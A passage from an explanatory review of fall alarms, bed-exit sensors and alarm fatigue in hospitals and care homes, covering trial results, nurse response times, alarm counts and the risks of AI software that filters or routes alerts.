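The first result was very close to the limit. An earlier report of the same trial, *BED ALARMS FOR THE PREVENTION OF FALLS IN HOSPITALS* (Haines, Pu and colleagues, 2024), gave similar estimates but did not show non-inferiority for either group. The 2025 paper used a statistical model designed for counts of events because the data did not fit the assumptions of the planned model. That change was sensible, but with a result this close, another reasonable analysis could easily change the conclusion.

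The wards also didn't fully follow the plan. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged that a patient's safety required it, and the wards assigned to have no alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly observations. Incomplete removal makes the groups more alike, so it can make removal look safer than it is. But patients on the no-alarm wards were also less likely to have a call bell or phone within reach, which may have caused some falls unrelated to the alarms.

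The estimated rate of falls with injury was about 0.7 per 1,000 bed days higher both with fewer alarms and with none, although both intervals include zero. Patients on wards without alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they did not rate their sleep better overall. Reported medication errors did not clearly change, although interruptions from alarms might be expected to cause some. The trial gives a hospital with many alarms fairly good reason to use fewer, but doesn't establish that removing them all is safe.

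Nurses in the United States may resist giving up fall alarms even if they doubt that the alarms work. *Alarm with care* (Turner, McNett and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 90% to 99% of US hospitals use them. Public insurance does not reimburse hospitals for injuries from falls during a stay. Nurses report pressure from managers to use alarms and fear of punishment if a patient falls, so an alarm can protect a nurse from blame even if it does not help the patient.

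Turner and colleagues designed a stepped-wedge trial in 30 US hospital units to test how much help staff need to use fewer alarms. Some units get an introductory session and monthly office hours with a coach. Others also get weekly coaching for the first month, monthly coaching after that, and help on call. The main outcome is how often the units use alarms. The researchers also track falls and injuries to check that using fewer alarms does no harm, which is the question the Melbourne trial tested.

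### Earlier warnings from AI systems

Newer systems try to give staff more time by predicting when a patient is about to get up. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes one at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in the US state of Georgia. A sensor uses laser light to measure movement around the bed, and software looks for signs that the patient is about to leave it. The founder of VirtuSense, which makes the system, estimates that it can detect these signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients rise. The device alerts staff and tells the patient that help is on the way.

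Emory first used the system on one unit, which then recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury. Local nurse leaders, managers and the digital team also worked out how staff should use the alerts, so a comparison of the unit before and after the project cannot show whether the improvement came from the sensor, the new way of working, or both. Emory has since extended the system to five more hospitals.

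Suppose a unit has 20 falls in the year before a project and 12 in the year after. If managers chose the unit because 20 was unusually high, the number would probably have dropped anyway. The unit may also have admitted steadier patients or hired more night staff in the second year. Even if the project caused the whole reduction, nurses may have prevented the falls by agreeing who goes to which room, which they could also have done with a cheap pressure pad.

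A randomised trial could introduce the new way of working in every unit but switch on the sensor's alerts in only half of them. The difference between the two groups would show what the sensor adds. Hospitals should want such a trial before buying these systems widely, particularly since the Nottingham pads also followed a pilot on one ward and the AmbIGeM software was also meant to warn staff before a fall.

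### Why the alerts prevented so few falls

Late arrival is probably a large part of the explanation. A nurse who gets a warning 30 to 60 seconds before the patient rises, and takes the average 65 seconds to respond, will arrive five to 35 seconds too late. A nurse who responds in 24 seconds, the median in the smart-sock study, would arrive before the patient stood up. A better sensor can therefore make a fast response more useful, and vice versa. The founder's figures apply only to some patients, and a confused patient may get up with hardly any warning.

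How quickly nurses respond depends partly on how many of them are free. The Nottingham wards had 28 beds and a night staff of four nurses and nursing aides, and one of them could be responsible for up to five sensors. If two of the four are helping one patient in the bathroom and a third is giving medicines, a second alert may have to wait. Sahota and colleagues suspected that nurses could not respond quickly enough, and they cite a US study that linked faster responses to call lights with fewer falls. None of the three trials varied the number of staff, so they don't show how many nurses a ward would need for alarms to work.

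False alarms may slow the response further. Pu and colleagues cite a finding that 52% of alarms were false, and Turner and colleagues give a range of 50% to 99% from several studies. In HFM Magazine's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, Shorr attributes the alarms' failure to reduce falls partly to nurses ignoring alarms after too many false ones. He adds that some patients may already have fallen by the time the alarm sounds.

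A more accurate sensor would solve only part of this problem, because most true alarms don't precede a fall either. The patients with pads in Nottingham had 85 bedside falls in about 9,750 bed days. If each patient left the bed or chair five times a day, a perfect sensor would have given about 570 alerts for every fall. A nurse who answered every alert would often have helped someone who could have managed alone. To do much better, software would have to predict which patients will fall when they get up, which is harder than detecting that they are getting up.

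Hospitals may also put alarms on the wrong patients. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a scoping review, cites a study in which alarm use depended more on the hospital unit's custom than on each patient's risk factors. Poor targeting is less likely to explain the Nottingham result, since most of those patients were at high risk. Limiting alarms to fewer patients might still help, because nurses would have fewer alerts to answer.

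Some of the alarms weren't working. Sahota and colleagues recorded 120 problems with their system, including disconnected sensors, removed batteries, and damaged or lost pagers. On 29 occasions, a working pager had been left on a desk or in a drawer, or taken home. A hospital with better equipment and more disciplined staff might get better results, but the trials took place on real wards with training and regular equipment checks, and many hospitals would probably do no better.

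### Why automatic action would not solve the problem

The failure of these alerts does not show that automatic action would prevent more falls. No safe automatic action can stop a person from falling. A machine cannot take a patient's arm and walk with them to the toilet. It could raise the bed rails or tighten a belt when the patient tries to get up, but that would restrain the patient, who might be hurt struggling against the belt or climbing over the rails.

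In the earlier comparison of the two designs, slow or inattentive staff made automatic action more attractive because the machine could do what the staff would do, but sooner. With falls, the machine can do almost nothing useful, so its benefit B is close to zero however quickly it acts. Poor alerts are therefore a reason to improve the response or spend the money on something else. Small automatic actions can still help, such as turning on a light so that the patient can see the floor, but a light won't prevent a fall when the patient's legs give way.

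The trials also tested only alerts meant to prevent falls. A device that calls for help after a fall, like the watches described earlier, could still shorten the time someone spends on the floor.

### Little evidence from care homes

All of the alarm trials described here took place in hospitals. Cochrane's *How effective are interventions designed to reduce falls in older people* summarises a 2025 review of 104 studies with 68,964 residents of care facilities. It reports that exercise, vitamin D, and programmes that staff adapt to each resident's circumstances probably reduce falls. Some of the studies examined assistive technology, but the summary contains no conclusion about alarms.

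*Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a systematic review, counted the advantages and drawbacks that articles about alarms mentioned. The most common drawback, at 38% of the total, was that alarms don't work on their own, and the most common advantage was that they improve care if staff use them properly. The counts reflect the opinions of people who write about alarms and don't measure how many falls alarms prevent.

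Alarms could work better in care homes than in hospitals. Half of the patients in the Nottingham trial left hospital within about nine days. A resident may live in a care home for years, which gives carers time to learn whose alerts usually matter. But a home may have only a few carers on duty at night, so a resident may wait longer for help than a hospital patient.

The lack of trials matters because some homes have used alarms heavily. In studies that the scoping review cites, 21% to 75% of residents had alarms before the homes tried to remove them. Residents also live with any harm from an alarm for much longer than hospital patients do. US inspectors may treat an alarm as a restraint if a resident sits still to avoid setting it off. Over months, sitting still can weaken the resident and make a fall more likely.

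## Alarm load in hospitals and care homes, counted and described

A nurse or carer who ignores an alert may have heard hundreds like it that week. In one hospital's intensive care units, monitors sounded 187 alarms a day per occupied bed, and on a children's ward fewer than one alarm in 200 needed a response. Nurses on that ward still reached the urgent alarms in about a minute, so the noise had not slowed their response to every alarm. Researchers have collected far fewer alarm counts in care homes. Some of the clearest figures are for call buttons, and much of what is known about sensors comes from interviews.

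### A month of alarms in intensive care

One of the fullest counts of hospital alarms dates from March 2013, when Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, about one every eight minutes at each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes from those patients alone.

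Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against the stored heart tracings and other signals, such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the tracings, produced 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart.

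True alarms seldom needed treatment either. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, and 502 of them were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, but that patient's implanted device stopped each episode automatically, so the monitor's alarms were unnecessary. Of the other 168 true alarms, only 12, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend drug treatment. A nurse who answered every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have found one of these emergencies about once in 320 trips, but ignoring the alarms would have meant missing patients who were dying.

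Better settings could have prevented many of the alarms. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message. Staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without it, the monitor can mistake paced beats for an abnormal rhythm.

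### What "72% to 99% false" measures

Articles about alarm fatigue often repeat that 72% to 99% of alarms are false, a range that appears in a 2013 nursing review by Sendelbach and Funk. Other papers differ in their figures and in what they count. In *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020) say that as many as 85% to 99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% and calls them all false. Bonafide and colleagues cite studies in which over 70% of alarms in adult intensive care were not relevant to the patient's safety.

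These ranges include both false alarms and true alarms that needed no response. Better sensors or software can reduce the false alarms, while wider limits or longer delays can reduce the unneeded true ones. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms in a video study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were valid, but only 50 were critical. A manager told that the other 99.6% were "false" might replace sensors that worked.

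*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that, under an international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. According to the paper, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. Someone still has to judge each case, and two experts may disagree about an alarm that led a nurse to check the patient and decide to do nothing.

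Sources disagree on whether the common figure of 150 to 400 alarms per patient covers a day or a nurse's shift. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives it per day. Lewandowska and colleagues give it per shift, which would mean two or three times as many alarms. The San Francisco count of 187 audible alarms a day fits the daily figure.

### How quickly nurses respond

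Two video studies in Philadelphia measured how nurses responded to alarms. In the earlier study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues observed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. In intensive care, 87.1% of the alarms were non-actionable, compared with 99.0% on the ward. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had recently been exposed to more non-actionable ones.

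This is some of the most direct evidence of alarm fatigue in real care, but there are other possible explanations. A nurse whose patient has set off 30 harmless alarms has good reason to think the next one is harmless too. A hectic two hours may also produce both more alarms and slower responses.

The later study followed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to the 50 alarms that mattered in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay. They evidently chose which alarms to answer, and mostly chose well. Fifty alarms is a small sample, though, and an average of one minute could include a few dangerously long delays.

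Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, when they had only one patient and when they were early in their shift. They were also faster if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention, as one would expect if people adjust to how often alarms prove useful. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster too, perhaps because they had not yet learned which alarms they could ignore.

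The earlier comparison of alerts with automatic action used one number, s, for the chance that a person acts on a true alert. The Philadelphia results suggest that s can be high for alarms that show how urgent they are, even when staff leave most other alarms unanswered for ten minutes. These results are less encouraging for care homes, because a simple bed alarm sounds the same when a steady resident gets up for the bathroom as when an unsteady one is about to fall.

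Michels and colleagues found that studies of alarm fatigue relied mostly on questionnaires and observation, and rarely on laboratory tests or physiological measurements. A questionnaire records how nurses feel about alarms, but an exasperated nurse may still respond within a minute. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more fatigue than those who worked fewer. If exposure were the main cause, one would expect a difference, although a survey this small could easily miss one. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is little evidence of exactly how the number of alarms relates to fatigue.

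Nurses have complained consistently about nuisance alarms. In surveys that Lewandowska and colleagues cite, 81% of respondents in 2006 thought these alarms were too frequent, as did 87% in 2016, after years of safety campaigns.

### Call buttons in nursing homes

Care homes are harder to study because many have no central record of their alarms. In *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, alarm fatigue accounted for 12 of the 61 drawbacks mentioned in the reviewed articles, but the review doesn't show how many alarms a carer hears.

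Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, measured response times directly. They spent 150 hours observing four nursing homes in New York State and another 90 hours timing responses in one of them, a public home with 300 beds. When a resident there presses a button, a light turns on above the door and an alarm normally sounds at the nurses' station. All 201 calls in the study come from the 90 hours in that home, a rate of about 2.2 calls per hour of observation.

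The home expected staff to respond within five minutes, but they missed this target about half the time. The average wait was nine minutes, so the average when staff missed the target must have been about 13 minutes or more. In 20 of the 201 calls, an aide came, asked the resident to wait and left to finish helping someone else. In about 3% of calls, the aide then forgot to return. Residents themselves alerted staff in 15 cases, sometimes by going to the door and shouting.

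These waits are probably longer than in a typical home. Ali and Li chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, and they measured waits around meals, when residents call most. They also give a wrong figure for how often staff found the right room by the light above the door. They report "more than 70%" of cases, but the count beside it, 86 of 201, is 43%.

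A call button is an advisory alert that a resident triggers on purpose, so false sensor readings can't explain the slow responses. Each aide looked after eight to 13 residents and couldn't leave one of them halfway through a transfer. Some lifts needed two people, so aides ran along the corridors looking for help. Many residents woke between 6:45 and 7:45 a.m., and bed, chair and call alarms could all go off together. One day the aides were so short of help that they asked the researchers to watch residents.

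The equipment made this worse. One type of console could display only one room number at a time, so each new call replaced the last. Staff had muted the console in one unit and covered it with a file in another. With the sound off, aides forgot to cancel more than 16% of the calls they had answered, so a colleague who saw the light might respond to a call that had already been answered. Some staff had pagers that showed the room number, but many muted them or left them at the nurses' station because they had no free hand to read them.

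Everyone in these homes, including housekeepers, was supposed to respond to alarms, but licensed nurses often walked past residents who had called. When an alert goes to everyone, each person can assume that someone else will answer it. Aides also believed that most calls were not urgent. That may have been true, but a resident who has waited 13 minutes for the toilet may try to get there alone.

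Carers who took nine minutes to answer bed-exit alerts would be far too late to prevent most falls. A more accurate sensor would do little for their care home until the home had more staff or a better way to share out the calls.

### Bed sensors and the work they create

Newer systems are meant to save staff work by replacing some of their rounds. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* (2025) evaluated a sensor that lies under the bed and measures movement, breathing and heart rate. Three care homes in western Canada used 8, 21 and 139 of these sensors. Staff could see on a screen whether a resident was in bed without opening the door and waking them.

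Of the 25 staff who answered a survey, 80% found the information useful and 64% thought the sensors helped keep residents safe. But only 54% said they trusted the notifications. One reason was that each sensor sent an update every minute over the home's Wi-Fi. A manager at the home with only eight sensors said the network became overloaded and alerts arrived late. Housekeepers also knocked sensors out of place when they moved beds, and someone then had to readjust them.

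One nurse remembered a resident who used to fall and then slide across the floor to the door to call for help, because he sometimes forgot his call button. A sensor that detects when he leaves his bed could spare him that even if carers arrive too late to prevent the fall, though this is a modest benefit compared with preventing it.

Staff who don't trust an alert system may keep doing manual checks alongside it. Chang and Wang, in *Caregivers' Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (2026), studied two homes for six months and interviewed 30 carers. The homes were introducing a system of motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers and microphones, with AI software that graded alerts by urgency. False alarms were frequent at first, so one carer and a colleague split the work of visiting rooms and writing everything down by hand. They continued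 even after the system had run stably for two weeks, because they worried that a resident might fall without setting off an alarm.

That carer kept up the rounds in case the system missed a fall, the hardest error to notice in an advisory system because it produces no alert. This was sensible while the system was new, but it meant that the sensors had added work instead of saving it. Another carer had heard a claim that the system gave no false alarms, and tested its fall detection by dropping a weighted pillow from different heights.

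Carers spent much of their effort reducing alerts. One spent two nights adjusting pressure mats for a resident with Parkinson's disease whose tremor kept setting them off, and she expected to do it again if the resident's medication changed. Another lengthened the interval between motion alerts from 15 to 30 minutes during breakfast and bathing, when staff were already in the room. For ten residents, this cuts the maximum from 40 alerts an hour to 20. In the rehabilitation area, the software misclassified stretching exercises as falls, so staff muted the less urgent alerts during therapy and checked the cameras before raising an alarm.

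For some residents who walked about at night, carers switched off the bed-exit alert and looked in on them instead. One carer explained that pacing was how a resident coped, so there was no need to stop her. A person who knows the resident can make this judgement, but an automatic lock triggered by the same sensor would have engaged every time she left her bed.

Carers also disagreed with each other. Day and night staff, one group concerned about falls and the other about sleep, argued for weeks before settling on different alert settings for each shift. Some carers resisted muting minor alerts during family visits because they feared missing something. One carer turned off a voice-activated alert that made a resident uneasy, and worried that a colleague would notice. Staff were deciding how much risk to accept, often informally and in the middle of a shift.

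The two homes were showcase institutions that Chang and Wang reached through a sensor company. Managers required carers to have a college education, and engineers kept improving the system. Carers elsewhere may have neither the time nor the confidence to recalibrate a mat at 11 at night, and are more likely to keep the default settings or unplug the device.

### Alerts at the bedside

Nurses can value a sensor for reasons other than its alarms. Walzer (2025), in *Experiences With an In-Bed Real-Time Motion Monitoring System on a Geriatric Ward*, studied a 20-bed hospital ward in Freiburg, Germany, where nurses used bed sensors for 18 weeks on patients they chose. The sensors could alert staff when a patient moved to the edge of the bed or left it. They also showed how much patients moved in their sleep. Nurses normally woke some patients every two or three hours to turn them and prevent pressure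 sores. With the sensor, they could let a patient who was moving enough stay asleep.

Nurses also said the alerts made them less anxious about falls, but their answers stayed vague when the researchers repeatedly asked for specific examples. One nurse thought a fall or two might happen without the system, and a colleague replied that the sensor couldn't have prevented those either. Given how little such alerts reduce falls in trials, the reassurance may be partly misplaced. Nine of the ten nurses who completed the survey wanted to keep the system, but the ward had 21 eligible nurses, and each group discussion had only three participants.

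During the day, physiotherapists sometimes forgot to switch off the alert before getting a patient out of bed. The resulting alerts were true, because the patient had got up, but non-actionable. Staff called them false alerts. A bedside button that pauses the alert for half an hour might prevent many of them.

A patient in Freiburg who had hoped to get to the toilet alone would say of the sensor, "Ha, the spy betrayed me again," when a nurse appeared. The nurse who told this story thought the alert had kept the patient, who had weak legs, safe, but the patient may have seen it as a lost chance to do something without help. Walzer didn't interview patients, and the nurses tended to treat such complaints as exceptions.

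In *The experiences of older adults with cognitive impairment*, Stephen and Campbell interviewed 11 patients with bed or chair alarms on a Melbourne ward. All had delirium, confusion or impulsiveness noted in their records. Researchers often leave such patients out of interviews, even though they are among the people most likely to get an alarm. Some participants found it comforting that the alarm would bring staff and saw it as a useful backup. Others found it uncomfortable, frustrating and restricting. Participants said that staff had not explained well what the alarms were for, and they wanted staff to decide about alarms person by person.

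Stephen and Campbell judged 34% of the alarms they observed to be false. That is far below the figures for heart monitors, but they watched only two sessions. The 11 patients put up with the annoyance of alarms and still had seven unwitnessed falls among them during their stays. The alarms did not necessarily fail each time, because a patient's alarm may not have been on.

### Delays, personal limits and routing

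A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. In San Francisco, 91% of alarms for one sign of poor blood flow to the heart lasted a minute or less, but that sign counts as important only if it lasts at least a minute.

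The harm from delaying an alarm depends on the emergency. A ten-second delay would have removed 143 of the 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco, leaving 25 that included all 12 dangerous ones. Staff would have learned of those 12 episodes ten seconds later, which seems acceptable given how much less noise there would have been. When a frail resident is getting out of bed, ten seconds may be all the time staff have to respond. A delay can also hide a pattern. A baby whose oxygen repeatedly drops for 20 seconds may need help, even though no single drop lasts long enough to sound the alarm.

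These figures show how many alarms a delay would remove, but not whether patients would be as safe. Some short alarms may have ended because a nurse intervened. To test the delay's safety, a hospital would have to use it and count the emergencies that staff reached too late.

The evidence is slightly better for alarm limits that staff adjust to each patient. In Shanmugham and colleagues' simulated ward, participants with adjusted alarms reported a lower workload and made errors on 2.6% of the alarms they dealt with, compared with 9.5% under the default settings. That is about one error for every four participants, rather than one per participant. However, the researchers knew in advance which alarms needed no action, whereas a nurse on a real ward has to guess. A limit that suits a patient one day may also be too wide a few days later.

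Hospitals usually change several things at once. Lewandowska and colleagues describe an American hospital where alarms fell by 30% after it introduced a package of measures. The share of staff who thought nuisance alarms were too frequent fell by 12%, so most of the irritation seems to have remained. These figures don't show which measure worked, or whether staff missed more emergencies afterwards.

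Sending each alert to one named person addresses a different problem, seen in the New York homes, where everybody was responsible for responding and some people walked past. It also spares the other staff the noise. But the chosen carer may be unable to respond, for example while holding someone upright in a shower, so the system needs to pass the alert on if nobody accepts it within a set time. It also needs a reliable network. Nurses at one American hospital told researchers that their phones and pagers sometimes delayed alerts or lost the signal, and overloaded Wi-Fi caused similar problems in Canada.

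### When software decides which alerts to send

AI filters combine these methods. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, designed one for a Japanese home that specialises in dementia care. They tested it on video of lunchtimes over seven days, with 28 residents and four nurses in three rooms. The software reduces each person to a moving skeleton and predicts whether a resident is about to stand up or lose balance. If it predicts either, it creates an alert, which must pass several tests before anyone receives it.

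Fixed rules discard the alert if the movement isn't urgent, if the resident is fully dependent and so should already have a nurse alongside, or if no nurse could arrive in time. The system then calculates a delay,

D = 0.5(1 − u) + 0.25r + 0.25c,

where u is the urgency of the movement, r is the share of nurses who are busy and c is a score for the resident's condition, all between 0 and 1. It discards the alert if the delay would be too long. Finally, the language model GPT-4 reads a description of the situation, rates the priority of the alert and chooses a nurse. If that nurse doesn't respond, the alert goes to the next one.

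Compared with sending every alert to all four nurses, the filter cut the average number each nurse received by 72.5%. Most of that reduction needs no AI, because sending each alert to just one of the four nurses would give each nurse 25% of the alerts on average, close to the filter's 27.5%. The separate results for the three rooms average about 20%, which doesn't fit the overall figure. If the 20% is right, the filter also discarded some alerts.

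Nahid and colleagues report an accuracy of 98%, compared with 78% for a version that used only rules. Accuracy here measures whether the system alerted the same nurse as staff did in the video, so the language model seems to have been good at choosing among the nurses. Sending every alert to everybody scores only 21%, even though the right nurse would always get the message. The "false negative rate" of 2.3% is also about alerts to the right nurse and doesn't mean that the system missed 2.3% of falls.

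The most worrying part is the rule that discards an alert unless a nurse can reach the resident at least a second before the resident is standing. A resident whom nobody can reach in time is especially likely to fall, and a late alert would still bring help to someone on the floor, so the rule makes sense only if the sole purpose is to prevent the fall. The test covered lunch, with nurses in the room. At night, with one carer two corridors away, the same rule would discard nearly every alert. Facilities can adjust the time limit, but they may not realise that they need to.

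The delay formula has a similar weakness. Even for the most urgent movement, the delay D is above zero whenever any nurse is busy, so the system waits longest when the staff are busiest. The rule for fully dependent residents relies on a nurse staying beside them, so it fails if that nurse leaves to help someone else.

A filter that suppresses an alert is responding automatically, because it withholds the alert without a carer's approval. Suppression can cause carers to miss an event, even though it looks harmless, and they cannot veto a decision they never see. If a tired carer ignores an alarm, it may sound again or a colleague may notice it. A filter that misclassifies a resident's unusual way of standing up may suppress the alert every night. Carers who mute an alert or raise a limit also accept missed events, but they know what they changed and can reverse it.

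Whether a filter that also removes some true alerts is worthwhile depends on how well staff respond without it. In the hypothetical care home with 533 fall alerts a year, 95 of them true, fatigued carers who answer 30% of true alerts reach about 28 residents. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. About half of the remaining 173 alerts are then true. If this persuades the carers to answer 60% of the true alerts that remain, they reach about 51 residents. But attentive carers who answer 90% of true alerts already reach about 85 residents without the filter, and with it they would have to answer every remaining true alert to match that.

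It is also hard to show that a filter rarely suppresses actionable alarms, because there are so few of them. To be 95% confident that it suppresses fewer than 1%, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 actionable alarms without a miss. The later Philadelphia study found 50 in 551 hours of video, so collecting 300 at that rate would take about 3,300 hours, far longer than seven lunchtimes. A hospital could safely run this test as a shadow deployment, with all the usual alarms left on. The Japanese system already logs the alerts it discards, and staff could compare that log with their records of falls.
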